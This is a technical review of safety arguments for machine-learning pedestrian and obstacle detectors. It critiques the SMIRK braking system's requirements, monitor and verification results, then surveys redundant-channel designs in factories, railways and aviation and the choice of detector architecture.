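- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
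- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

The 80 metres fit the four-second rule, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. The 93% has a weaker basis, because the team took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that SMIRK could reach it. This does not establish that a detector with this accuracy is safe enough. None of the limits is derived from an acceptable accident rate, the step that Werling and colleagues found missing from the standards.

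The component must also identify pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. The requirements on size and appearance were added late, after reviewers from the partner organisations noticed they were missing. Each reviewer had read the draft specification with a checklist, and the group then met to compare findings. The appearance requirement later proved very important.

A matrix in the safety case links each of these requirements to requirements on the data. The 7% limit on misses is linked to only one, that the images must include every type of pedestrian in the operating domain. The team used the eight types in the simulator's catalogue: three men and three women in casual, business casual and business clothes, a child, and a male construction worker. Each appeared in the same 616 scenarios, crossing the road at various speeds, angles and distances in 560 of them and walking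 or running along it in the other 56. To represent other objects, the team used five plain shapes (a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder) in 20 scenarios each.

All images of the same simulated person look much alike, so the team never put one person in two datasets. The training data contained the casual man, the business casual woman, the business man and the cylinder. The internal test data contained the casual woman, the business casual man, the sphere and the cone. The verification data contained the business woman, the child, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid.

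This means the verification tests whether the detector works on people it was not trained on. It also means the detector trained on only three of the eight types, with no children and nobody in work clothes. The data as a whole includes every type, as required, and its mix of men, women and children roughly follows Swedish figures for fatal pedestrian accidents, with the share of women raised for fairness.

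### Reasons for the detector

The team used an unmodified YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5 with 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters. According to the model development log, speed and accuracy figures published by its maker, Ultralytics, suggested that this version offered the best balance for SMIRK. A feasibility check in the simulator then confirmed that it worked. This evidence is stronger than the precedent cited in Hawkins' stop-sign example because it is based on measurements, although Ultralytics made them on other images. The log records no comparison with another type of detector on SMIRK's own data.

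The team trained the network from scratch for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. The network changes with every epoch, and YOLOv5 chooses which version to keep by using a fitness function to give each one a single score. The default score strongly favours tight boxes, because 10% of it is average precision at an IoU of 0.5 and 90% is the mean of average precision at ten IoU values from 0.5 to 0.95.

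Borg and colleagues used only average precision at 0.5 because a simple measure is easier for a reviewer to interpret. It also suits the task, since SMIRK has to determine whether the object ahead is a person, and a slightly loose box barely affects that. They considered adding terms for fairness or for particular conditions, but warned that any such formula builds in trade-offs that the whole team should agree on.

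Like mAP in the stop-sign example, the chosen score is not tied to the confidence threshold that the car uses. When a detector is already good, the score also hardly changes, even if misses rise sharply. In the verification data, adding the monitor lowered average precision for pedestrians closer than 50 metres only from 0.995 to 0.976, while the number of misses rose almost eighteenfold. Developers of a braking system would learn more by discarding versions that exceed the limit on false detections and then comparing the misses of the rest, separately for each type of pedestrian.

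The team set the confidence threshold at 0.448, using 27,843 images held back from training, to produce 0.1% false detections per image. The team says this includes a safety margin, but 0.1% is also the limit in the requirement. The only shape in those images was the cylinder, which was also in the training images, so the threshold was unlikely to keep false detections at that level for new shapes.

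### The monitor

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. SMIRK's autoencoder keeps 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its input. It learns to reconstruct the images in its training set, so a poor reconstruction suggests that an image is unlike them. The monitor measures the mean squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels, and rejects the image if it exceeds 0.004.

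The team set that limit so that the monitor rejected roughly as many validation samples as there were outliers in the validation set. At that setting, it wrongly rejects about one pedestrian for every outlier it lets through. The development data contained few outliers, so the monitor can't have wrongly rejected many pedestrians there. But nothing limited how often it would reject people who looked different from the three in training.

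The team first gave the monitor the whole image. This worked well for large changes, such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone covers so little of the picture that it barely changed the reconstruction error. The team then tried using only the area around the detected object. Stretching the contents of the bounding box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked better than cutting out a square centred on the object or padding the box with grey to make it square.

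At close range the monitor could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people, which Borg and colleagues attribute to the small number of close-up images in the training data. They compared the reconstruction errors with no minimum distance and with minimum distances of 10, 20 and 30 metres. The errors separated cylinders from people much more clearly with a 30-metre minimum, but the monitor would then be off for much of an approach, so they settled on 10 metres. Below that distance, SMIRK relies on the detector and the rule engine. With a four-second trigger, this mainly matters when the car approaches at less than 9 km/h or an object suddenly appears just in front of it.

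Once the monitor has rejected an object, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show. The team justified this "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" policy by the fact that the operating domain never contains more than one object. One benefit is that a cone rejected at 30 metres stays rejected when it comes within the range where the monitor is off. But if the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian even once before braking starts, SMIRK will not brake at all.

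### Verification on 208,884 images

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had no part in developing the model, ran the verification. The table gives their results for the four requirements about detection errors.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
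| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also easily met the position requirement, with a largest error of 12.8 centimetres. Infotiv's engineers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The last row of the table does not support that conclusion. The written requirement allows at most 1% of sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results tables use a limit of 3% without explaining the change. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the monitor SMIRK meets only the 3% limit. A reviewer would need to know when and why the limit changed, because if the 3% is a mistake, the component fails one of its own requirements.

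The percentages in the first row are also easy to misread, because the team divided the number of correct detections by all images, including those with no pedestrian in view. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Among images that showed a pedestrian within 80 metres, the detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% on its own and in 98.0% with the monitor.

The monitor was there to reject false detections, and the system passed on this measure only with the monitor in place. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23. Subtracting the pedestrian scenarios from the totals in the published tables leaves 708 images of cubes and pyramids within 80 metres, which account for 306 of the 330 false detections. Without the monitor, the detector therefore mistook the shape for a person in about 43% of these images. The same calculation gives 60% for the spheres and cones in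 the internal test data, and the monitor rejected every one of these shapes.

This is hard to see from the 0.21% figure because shapes made up less than half a percent of the images. If the team had included a third as many, the detector would have met the requirement without a monitor, and with ten times as many it would have failed by a wide margin. On the road, SMIRK uses the detector only after the radar has found something on a collision course, so the more relevant number is how often the detector mistakes such an object for a person. It did so roughly half the time for shapes it had not seen before.

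### Who the monitor rejected

The monitor also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. (One table gives 2,972, apparently repeated from the row for 80 metres, but correct detections fell by 2,762, which added to 165 makes 2,927.) The total is still well under the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues report it as a pass.

They do not discuss who the additional 2,762 missed pedestrians were, but their results for subsets of the data can be used to work this out. Misses rose by 13 for women, 203 for children, and 2,546 for men. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker, so he accounts for 92% of the increase. All the additional misses occurred within 50 metres.

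The paper does not give a separate miss rate for the construction worker within 50 metres, but it can be estimated. The three verification pedestrians went through identical scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 to 31,000 of the images within that distance. The worker's miss rate is then 8 to 9%, which is above the limit, compared with 0.8% for the child. Borg and colleagues did check separately whether SMIRK met its requirements for children, whom they call the most troublesome group. Children were the most troublesome group for the detector alone, which missed many of them beyond 80 metres. With the monitor added, average precision was lower for the worker than for the child.

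The monitor arguably met its requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data, since nobody in that data wore work clothes. The child was also absent from the training data, but the monitor rejected few children, perhaps because stretching each box to standard proportions removes most of the difference in height and leaves clothing visible. This requirement conflicts with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The conflict affects anyone who looks unlike the training data, including road workers, who are among the people a car on a country road is most likely to meet.

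A limit on the average miss rate over all pedestrians cannot reveal this. If three types were equally common and SMIRK missed two of them as rarely as it missed the woman and the child here, it could miss the third in about 20% of images before the average reached 7%. Applying the limit to each type would have exposed the problem. The team already had the data to do this, since the matrix ties the 7% limit to the requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian.

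The same is true of pedestrians at the edge of the image. The detector alone missed 16% of people whose bounding boxes touched the edge, and the detector with the monitor missed 22%. The log of known errors includes this weakness. It is probably less serious, because someone walking into view is usually fully visible a moment later.

The rule about permanent rejection makes the worker's miss rate of 9% per image harder to interpret. That rate would be tolerable if the next image corrected each miss a tenth of a second later, but SMIRK's rule prevents this. The important figure is the share of approaches in which the monitor rejects the worker before the car starts to brake, and it cannot be calculated from a count of single images. The 2,546 rejections could come from a few dozen of his 616 scenarios or from several hundred. They do tend to occur close together, because the number of five-image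 sequences with two or more misses rose from 201 to 3,499, and isolated misses would not have had that effect.

A less drastic rule might reject an object only after several suspicious images, or accept it again after several normal ones. The team could also add construction workers to the monitor's training data. Either change would require new verification data with people the developers had not seen, because the current set would have influenced the design.

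### Braking in the simulator

The team also ran the complete system to check whether the car stops in time, which image tests do not show. The team described each situation by the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and by the car's speed. This produced 2,430 combinations, which the team reduced to 25 by pairwise testing. This method ensures that any two values, such as "child" and "far away", occur together in at least one scenario. The team selected 13 scenarios with shapes in the same way, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

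SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, in each case at the first image after the time to collision fell below four seconds. It never braked for a shape. The slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the time allowed.

Two of the 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres from a car travelling at 11 m/s, and the car had slowed to 3.1 m/s when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit them at 15.99 m/s. The short distances explain why the car could not stop in either case, but the paper does not explain why it hardly slowed in the second. Braking as hard as in the first would have brought it down to about 12 m/s. Both scenarios count as passes because the test criterion was whether SMIRK started to brake.

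The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him in all four and in the four repeats with random changes. This is weak evidence that the rejections do not matter. If the monitor rejected him in 9% of approaches, eight successes in a row would still happen almost half the time. Pairwise testing is good at finding pairs of conditions that always cause a failure, but estimating the rate of an occasional failure takes many more runs.

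The final judgement on the system tests was also less independent than the work on the images. The paper's first three authors decided in an online meeting that SMIRK had met both of its main machine learning safety requirements. They came from RISE and Semcon, which had developed the model.

### What the simulator leaves out

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator shows only what a script puts there, and that little besides moving clouds changes from one scene to the next. This particularly limits the examples of things that are not pedestrians. Photographs from a real road contain many posts, bushes, animals and shadows, while SMIRK's detector had only an empty landscape and a cylinder. The team found that the detector could not distinguish people from shapes at all without the cylinder images. They consider it an open question how to specify such examples for simulated data.

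The radar is similarly simple, in that every pedestrian has the same radar signature and all the shapes share another. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the system tests. Having only eight pedestrian models is a further limit. The 202,712 pedestrian images in the test show only three people, so they provide good evidence about angles and distances but very little about how people differ. The construction worker is one man in one set of clothes, so his miss rate might not apply to a worker dressed differently.

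RISE states in the code repository that the safety case covers only the problems introduced by machine learning. It assumes that the organisation meets ISO 26262 in full and provides no assurance for third-party software, including the libraries that supply both the detector and the monitor. The team wrote SMIRK in Python, which it does not consider suitable for a real vehicle, and RISE forbids using the system in one.

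Project members found it hard to accept that a badly placed box on a real pedestrian counts as a false detection, so the authors recommend training everyone who has to read the results. They reserve "false positive" for such errors in single images, and use "ghost braking" when the car brakes without cause. They also learned that companies do not want their names on anything that might suggest legal liability. To keep the project going, they removed most of the information about which partner had done what, and they acknowledge that this weakens the work. A manufacturer could not do the same in a real safety case, because an assessor has to know who made each decision and whether that person was competent and independent.

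The SMIRK paper also reports that even this minimal operating domain produced a large safety case. Adding a second pedestrian, rain or oncoming traffic would affect almost every part of the safety case, from the hazard analysis to the data and the tests.

### Later use

The companion paper on the software, *SMIRK* by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, offers the system as a basis for research on requirements, testing and verification. One later project, *PCICF* (2025), extends SMIRK's data to groups of pedestrians in a new dataset called MoreSMIRK, which has 104 sequences of up to three people crossing from either side. *PCICF* uses these simulated crossings as a reference for finding similar events in recordings of real traffic, and does not extend the safety case.

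Extending SMIRK to groups of people would require replacing the permanent rejection rule, which is justified only when there is a single object. With two people in view, the software would have to track which one the monitor had rejected, and a tracking error could apply the rejection to the wrong person.

AI Sweden describes the safety argument and its 34 artefacts as "proof" that SMIRK's learned component has achieved its safety goals. "Proof" is too strong, given the results for the construction worker and the unexplained change from 1% to 3%. Readers can see both problems only because the team published its requirements alongside detailed results, and not just a summary showing a 3.2% miss rate against a limit of 7%.

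## Cases from factories, railways and aircraft: adding a second channel

When SMIRK's detector misses a pedestrian, only the driver can still brake. The main reason to add a second channel is that a driverless train or a robot arm needs another component that still acts when the detector returns nothing.

Developers also hope that a second channel will reduce the evidence they need about the network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual approach in aviation, where development assurance levels run from A, the most rigorous, to E. A designer can build a simple monitor to level A and the complicated function it monitors only to level C. CLEARSY, a French company that develops safety-critical railway software, goes much further. Its paper *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that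 safety can rest solely on a conventional controller, so nobody has to justify how the network works internally.

### Checker, vote and fallback

A conventional checker compares the network's answer with something that ordinary software can measure. In a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe an automated taxiing system. A network finds the runway centreline for the aircraft to follow. A monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it is outside its safety margins, or if a conventional vision algorithm's estimate of the line differs greatly from the network's.

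This arrangement protects against wrong answers as long as the checker has its own measurement and the two components do not fail together. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) ask developers to look for common-cause failures, where one condition disables both components, and cascading failures, where one component brings down the other. In *SafeDSE*, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026) point out that a checker covers random hardware faults in the detector's processor core only if it runs on a different core. Separate cores do not help if both programs contain the same design fault, so developers also need to write the two programs in different ways.

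Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for applying the trade-off between levels A and C to a learned component. Developers must build the network to at least level C, the monitor must detect every failure of the network under all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable the monitor. They think isolation could meet the third condition, but doubt that anyone can meet the first two for a neural network.

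Several detectors can also run on the same scene, with their outputs combined by voting. Software groups overlapping boxes of the same class, then applies a rule to decide which groups to keep. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compare three rules: keep every group, keep a group if at least half the detectors contributed to it, or keep it only if all of them did. With two detectors, half means one, so the first two rules are identical. A real majority vote needs at least three detectors.

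They illustrate this with a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person and one finds the bicycle. Neither finds the dog, so no rule can recover it. Keeping every group recovers the person and the bicycle, while requiring agreement recovers only the person.

Nagao and Machida measure this in two ways. Coverage is the share of objects and false boxes that at least one detector handles correctly, and certainty is the share that all of them handle correctly. The reliability of any voting rule lies between the two. The upper limit is hard to reach in practice, because the rule would have to keep a bicycle that only one detector found and reject a shadow that only one detector mistook for a person, even though each gets one vote.

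Voting therefore protects against mistakes that the detectors do not share. To make shared mistakes less likely, Morikawa and Matsubara recommend three or more components that either use different kinds of input or have different models, training data and development teams.

A fallback is a simpler system that takes over when the detector fails. Fenn and colleagues explain that in the basic version, the main component has to detect its own failure and hand over. This works for a crashed program or a dead camera but not for a missed person, because the detector then returns the same empty list as it would for an empty room. Designers can instead have a monitor trigger the handover, or run the fallback all the time and let either channel stop the machine.

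A fallback also needs a safe state to put the machine in. Cima and colleagues note that braking to a standstill is fairly simple for a car or a taxiing aircraft, but it may not be safe to stay stopped on a motorway or a runway.

### How often both channels miss

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either finds the person. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. In practice, a pedestrian who is dark, distant or half hidden is likely to be hard for both to detect.

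The correlation ρ measures how far the two channels' misses coincide, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for identical ones. If each channel has a miss rate of p, both miss together at a rate of p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, this is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.7%, nearly seven times the rate for independent channels.

| Correlation of misses | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Both miss, if each misses 0.1% |
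|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |

Correlation between the channels' misses increases joint misses by a larger factor when each channel rarely misses. In the right-hand column, a correlation of 0.3 makes joint misses about 300 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent. If the car brakes only when both detectors report a pedestrian, adding the second detector increases the number of pedestrians missed. The pair then misses 9.75% of pedestrians if the misses are independent and 8.3% at a correlation of 0.3.

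Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between the errors of networks that classify small images, such as handwritten characters. They varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made them less accurate. Giving each network a different view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though the errors were still far from independent.

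These were classifiers working on toy images, so the 0.60 may not hold for pedestrian detectors on a road. It does show that separate data and architectures are not enough to assume that two channels fail independently. Conventional software has the same problem. *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program, dates from the 1970s. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of fault caused most of these joint failures. Later work found that several versions can still be more reliable than one, so a second channel can still help, although correlated failures reduce how much the safety argument can claim for it.

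Assuming that two channels fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one case in a million takes about three million test cases without a failure. If the system consists of two independent channels, it is enough to show that each fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, which takes about 3,700 failure-free cases per channel. Because the assumption replaces more than 99% of the test data, it needs good evidence of its own.

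Developers can easily collect some of that evidence by counting the objects that both detectors miss in the same test set. Suppose each detector misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians. The expected number of shared misses is 25 if the misses are independent and about 168 if their correlation is 0.3. Nagao and Machida made this object-by-object comparison in the CARLA driving simulator for pairs and triples built from different models and cameras. They recommend using the results for pairs to decide which third detector to add.

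Counting shared misses only reveals common causes present in the test data. For example, if the data includes no images taken in low sun, the count cannot show that low sun blinds both cameras. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, found no method for identifying common-cause failures in redundant networks.

### A robot arm under three cameras

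Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a person detector for a factory hall where workers, automated vehicles and a fixed robot arm share the floor. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues explain that the arm must stop when a person comes near but keep working when a vehicle does, because they do not count a collision between the two machines as a safety hazard.

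Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth images from different angles. Neural networks detect people and vehicles, and a conventional motion detection algorithm is the fallback for people the networks miss. The team tested the networks in its own laboratory on 2,520 frames with 7,532 annotated people. The networks missed 1,897 of them, or 25%.

The team looked for situations that are difficult for detectors, so this miss rate does not represent an ordinary working day. It is still very far from the target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Kurzidem and colleagues suggest combining nine consecutive frames to close the gap, but acknowledge that the calculation holds only if misses in different frames are independent.

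They sort the misses into three groups: people hidden behind something, such as a box they are carrying; people in unusual poses, such as bending to tie a shoe; and people with an unexpected appearance, such as a worker in a fire protection suit. The extra cameras mainly help with the first group, because a box that hides a worker from one camera may not hide the worker from another. They help much less with the fire suit, which looks unfamiliar from every angle.

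If the three cameras failed independently, they would all miss the same person in about 1.6% of cases, and if they always failed together, in 25%. The 25% figure alone does not show the actual rate, but the team could measure it by grouping its annotations by person and moment.

Motion detection does not depend on what a person looks like, so it can catch someone in a fire suit or a strange pose as long as they move, but it cannot find a worker who stands still to read a gauge. The most worrying case is a worker who has collapsed beside the arm. The network may miss the person because of the pose, and the motion detector because the person is not moving, so a single event can defeat both channels.

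Motion detection also cannot tell a worker from a vehicle. If any movement nearby stops the arm, it will stop for every passing vehicle, which the factory wanted to avoid. If the software ignores movement that the network has labelled as a vehicle, both channels will miss a worker whom the network mislabels as a vehicle. The fallback's value depends heavily on how the software resolves this conflict. The white paper gives a miss rate only for the network, not for motion detection or the two combined.

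A partial remedy would be to assume that a person is still there until the cameras have detected them leaving. The arm would then stay stopped for the collapsed worker, provided at least one channel had detected them entering.

### The driverless regional train

A driverless train has to detect obstacles without a driver as a fallback. In the German research project safe.trAIn, Siemens and its partners worked out how to argue that a learned obstacle detector for a regional train is safe. Their method, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, starts from a list of things that can go wrong because a component is learned, such as inaccurate labels or unreliable behaviour in rare situations. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, divide it into four steps:

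1. Experts in AI, safety and railways list the concerns that apply to the system.
2. They break each concern down into goals specific to the train.
3. They turn each goal into a verifiable requirement, which is either met or not met.
4. The developers collect the evidence and keep improving the system until it meets every requirement.

The worked example is a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. One concern is that training and test images from a simulator may differ from real ones. The team therefore sets two goals, each with its own requirement. The network should perform about equally well on both kinds of image, so the difference in mean IoU must stay below a threshold. Its internal activations should also be similar for both, so the difference between the activation patterns must stay below a second threshold.

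A person has to review at least x% of the labels. The team also trains one copy of the network on accurate labels and another on deliberately degraded ones, to see how much label errors matter. Some requirements depend on judgement. For example, at least n independent experts must approve the reasons for choosing the model.

The paper leaves x, n and all the thresholds as symbols for experts to fill in, and warns that the effect of a component's score on the safety of the whole train may be unclear. A network that performs equally badly on real and simulated images would pass the requirement for simulated images, so that requirement works only alongside a minimum score on real images.

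The method's main benefit is that it shows which parts of the argument are missing. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, list 22 concerns for the train. They consider existing methods adequate for many of them, including overfitting, label errors and lack of robustness. For four concerns, the project could not demonstrate a sufficient remedy:

- Simulated images may differ from real ones in ways that matter, and the authors know of no publication that has shown otherwise.
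- The detector may be unreliable in corner cases, which developers would first have to identify.
- The project did not address how to handle the detector's uncertainty.
- Conditions on the line may drift away from the training data, and the project did not apply the available methods for detecting this.

Both authors work for Siemens, which makes their admission more credible than a claim of success would have been. They dismiss the concern that obstacles will change, on the grounds that humans will not evolve during the life of a train. But other kinds of obstacle can become common in that time, as electric scooters have since many of today's trains entered service.

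The open concerns are a good reason to add a second channel. Developers have no complete list of corner cases, but a channel that works on a different physical principle may detect an obstacle of a kind missing from the network's training data. The safety case would then need a requirement for the pair, such as a maximum share of obstacles that both channels miss.

SAFEXPLAIN, the project behind AI-FSM, designed safety architectures for machine learning software in three roles: supplying additional safety information, intervening in the management of safety, and performing the safety function itself. The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the European Commission's CORDIS site, covers the work up to March 2024. By then, the partners had moved case studies from cars, space and railways onto NVIDIA's Orin processor and built a smaller example with most of the elements the three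 share. The report is evidence that the designs could run on the intended hardware, but it contains no error rates, so it does not show how many misses the architectures catch.

### Using visible rails to show that a track is clear

The controller CLEARSY developed in a study for the International Union of Railways (UIC) is the most direct attempt at a safety argument that doesn't depend on the network. Henon (2025) presented the design for the UIC in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*.

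A network called U-Net receives an image from one camera and proposes the path of the free track ahead. The controller, which contains no machine learning, takes an image from a second camera and looks for the edges of rails along the proposed path. It then checks that the rails are parallel, 1,435 millimetres apart, and within the permitted limits for curvature and slope. If every check passes, it calculates how far the verified path extends. Otherwise it outputs a free distance of zero.

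The developers trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached an accuracy of about 90%. Henon calls the training set a bit small and unbalanced. These limits are in a sense deliberate, because the design is supposed to be safe whatever the network proposes. A poor proposal should fail the check and stop the train, delaying it.

The safety argument depends on the controller always reporting a shorter distance than is really free. Henon derives this property from four others: a path that passes the check is really a free track, the distance formulas are correct, the code implements them correctly, and the hardware runs the code correctly. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes how CLEARSY developed the controller with the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and prove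 that the program satisfies it.

Such a proof can cover the code, but it cannot show that a path with two visible rails is free of obstacles. According to Henon's slides, only a free track can look like two parallel lines 143.5 centimetres apart in front of the train. A person standing between the rails is a likely counterexample. Suppose the camera is 3 metres above a straight, level track and midway between the rails. Shoulders 50 centimetres wide and 1.4 metres above the ground would hide a strip of ground about 94 centimetres wide. The rails are 143.5 centimetres apart, so both would remain visible.

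The controller would not detect this, because it scans the image only along the lines the network proposes. The network might end its path at the person's feet, but safety would then depend on the network. The check may also miss someone standing just outside the rails but within the width of the train. At a junction, the network could propose a free track that the train will not take. Henon mentions that multiple tracks need additional details.

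CLEARSY could extend the controller to check the surface between and beside the rails, although sleepers, ballast and shadows are much less regular than steel rails. The basic idea is still good, because a checker can confirm that an object is absent if its absence leaves something visible to check. A light curtain works this way, since its beams reach the receiver only if nothing interrupts them. In the Fraunhofer hall, the depth cameras could check for bare floor all around the robot arm, which would also detect the worker who has collapsed.

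A checker cannot determine from an empty list of boxes whether a detector has missed a pedestrian. It has to detect pedestrians itself, which makes it a second detector with misses of its own. Fenn and colleagues discuss a method from the car industry that enlarges every box by a factor proved sufficient to enclose the object. This helps only with boxes that already overlap an object, because a missed object has no box to enlarge.

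CLEARSY's claim therefore holds only if the visible evidence rules out every dangerous obstacle and stopping is safe. Even then, the operator needs evidence about the network to know how often the train will stop unnecessarily. Henon says that the approach works best for problems that are easier to verify than to solve, and that the system is a proof of concept with poor accuracy at a distance. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) calls the result a breakthrough, while Lecomte describes ongoing work that does not address full certification.

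### Looking for other aircraft

Daedalean's visual traffic detector looks for other aircraft in the sky, where there is no fixed reference like railway tracks. It supplements the collision avoidance equipment that many aircraft already carry. That equipment depends on compatible equipment in the other aircraft, but a camera can also find gliders and drones that have none.

Each system is a second channel for the other when both can detect an aircraft. Only the camera works for an aircraft without the equipment, so developers who want to count the two systems as redundant have to do so separately for each kind of traffic.

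A 12-megapixel camera in the nose takes the pictures, and conventional software cuts each one into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. A network returns boxes for each tile, and a conventional tracker links the boxes from successive pictures. A new box starts a tentative track, which the system reports only after further detections confirm it. If the network then misses the aircraft in a few pictures, the tracker estimates the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. Cima and colleagues chose conventional software for this part because it makes the safety analysis easier.

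The tracker covers isolated errors of both kinds, but it cannot start a track for an aircraft that the network never detects. It also works on the network's output, so it is not an independent channel. The usual tracking methods assume that errors in successive pictures are uncorrelated. Cima and colleagues explain that an isolated error may disappear if a single pixel changes, but the assumption fails in conditions with little training data, where an error in one picture makes an error in the next more likely. They recommend measuring average errors separately for different parts of the operating domain, so that a good overall average cannot hide poor performance in such conditions. Some misses cannot be corrected by any tracker. For example, one of their pictures contains a helicopter that is a single pixel in size.

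The report is a design study and contains no detection rates. EASA and Daedalean removed the tracker analysis, the fault trees and the assignment of assurance levels from the public version for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check how much credit the tracker received.

Cima and colleagues come close to contradicting CLEARSY on the value of checkers. They conclude that a safety monitor with fallback controls cannot be a general alternative to guarantees about the network itself. Recognising a dangerous situation may be as hard as the original task, and if the monitor has to be that complicated, they would rather put the effort into the detector. Even a perfect monitor would only reveal the network's failures, however frequent they are. They want the network, the tracker and the monitor for unfamiliar inputs to share a high assurance level, even if a checker is added.

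Daedalean develops learned avionics and CLEARSY develops conventional safety software, so each company's position suits its business. But their different tasks explain most of the disagreement. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a train can stop and has rails to check. Cima and colleagues make the related point that an enlarged picture of an aircraft, used as an explanation, is clear proof that a detection is correct, but the absence of a detection is much harder to justify.

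The hazard analysis compares using the same detector to advise a pilot with using it to provide input to a fully autonomous flight control system. If the detector stops working without any warning while another aircraft is on a collision course, the analysis classifies the failure as hazardous with a pilot on board and catastrophic without one.

The pilot is therefore the second channel in the advisory version. The lower classification depends on an explicit assumption that the crew stay as alert to other traffic as they would without the system. This assumption may become less true the better the detector works, because a pilot who has seen it find every aircraft for months has less reason to keep looking out of the window.

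## Experiments on the choice and structure of the detector

A second channel limits the harm from the detector's misses, but the team still has to choose a detector. Most teams start from an existing design and justify it with published results. They can also change the network's structure or training so that a reviewer can understand more of what it does.

### Single-stage, two-stage or transformer

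Published advice on which detector family to choose is contradictory. *Extending Dataset Pruning to Object Detection* (2025) describes two-stage detectors as more accurate than single-stage ones, particularly on small or overlapping objects. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) says the difference is slight and that transformers perform better and are more robust. According to *Human Scanpath Prediction in Target-Present Visual Search with Semantic-Foveal Bayesian Attention* (2025), single-stage detectors are faster and, increasingly, more accurate. These are general remarks about whole families, and a team could cite one of them to support almost any choice.

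Test results are more useful when they come from images like those the detector will process. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that many well-known results come from general photo collections such as COCO, whereas a car needs a detector that works on road scenes. It also singles out SSD, a fast single-stage detector, as weak on small objects, which on a road include pedestrians, cyclists and signs.

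*Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks* (Feifel, 2025) lists the log-average miss rates of a dozen pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, a standard set of street scenes. Two of them, the two-stage F2DNet and Feifel's own single-stage detector, share a backbone called HRNet, which allows a closer comparison. On the usual benchmark, which leaves out people who are less than 65% visible, their miss rates are nearly equal, at 8.7% for F2DNet and 8.8% for the single-stage detector. On these more heavily occluded people, the rates are 32.6% and 41.6%. The second stage may not be the cause, since different teams trained the two networks and F2DNet has other special components. Still, if the hazard analysis includes a child stepping out from behind a van, who is heavily occluded at first, the team has a good reason to test a two-stage detector even if it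 does no better on the usual benchmark.

*Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) reports that a single-stage method lost 14% of its performance under eight kinds of image corruption, while two-stage competitors lost between 19% and 38%. The two-stage methods in that comparison consist of a complete detector followed by a separate program that estimates each object's position and orientation, so the result does not show that Faster R-CNN is more fragile than YOLO. Pedestrian detectors can be fragile, though. Feifel shows a photograph in which random black and white pixels make a detector stop detecting the person directly in front of the car.

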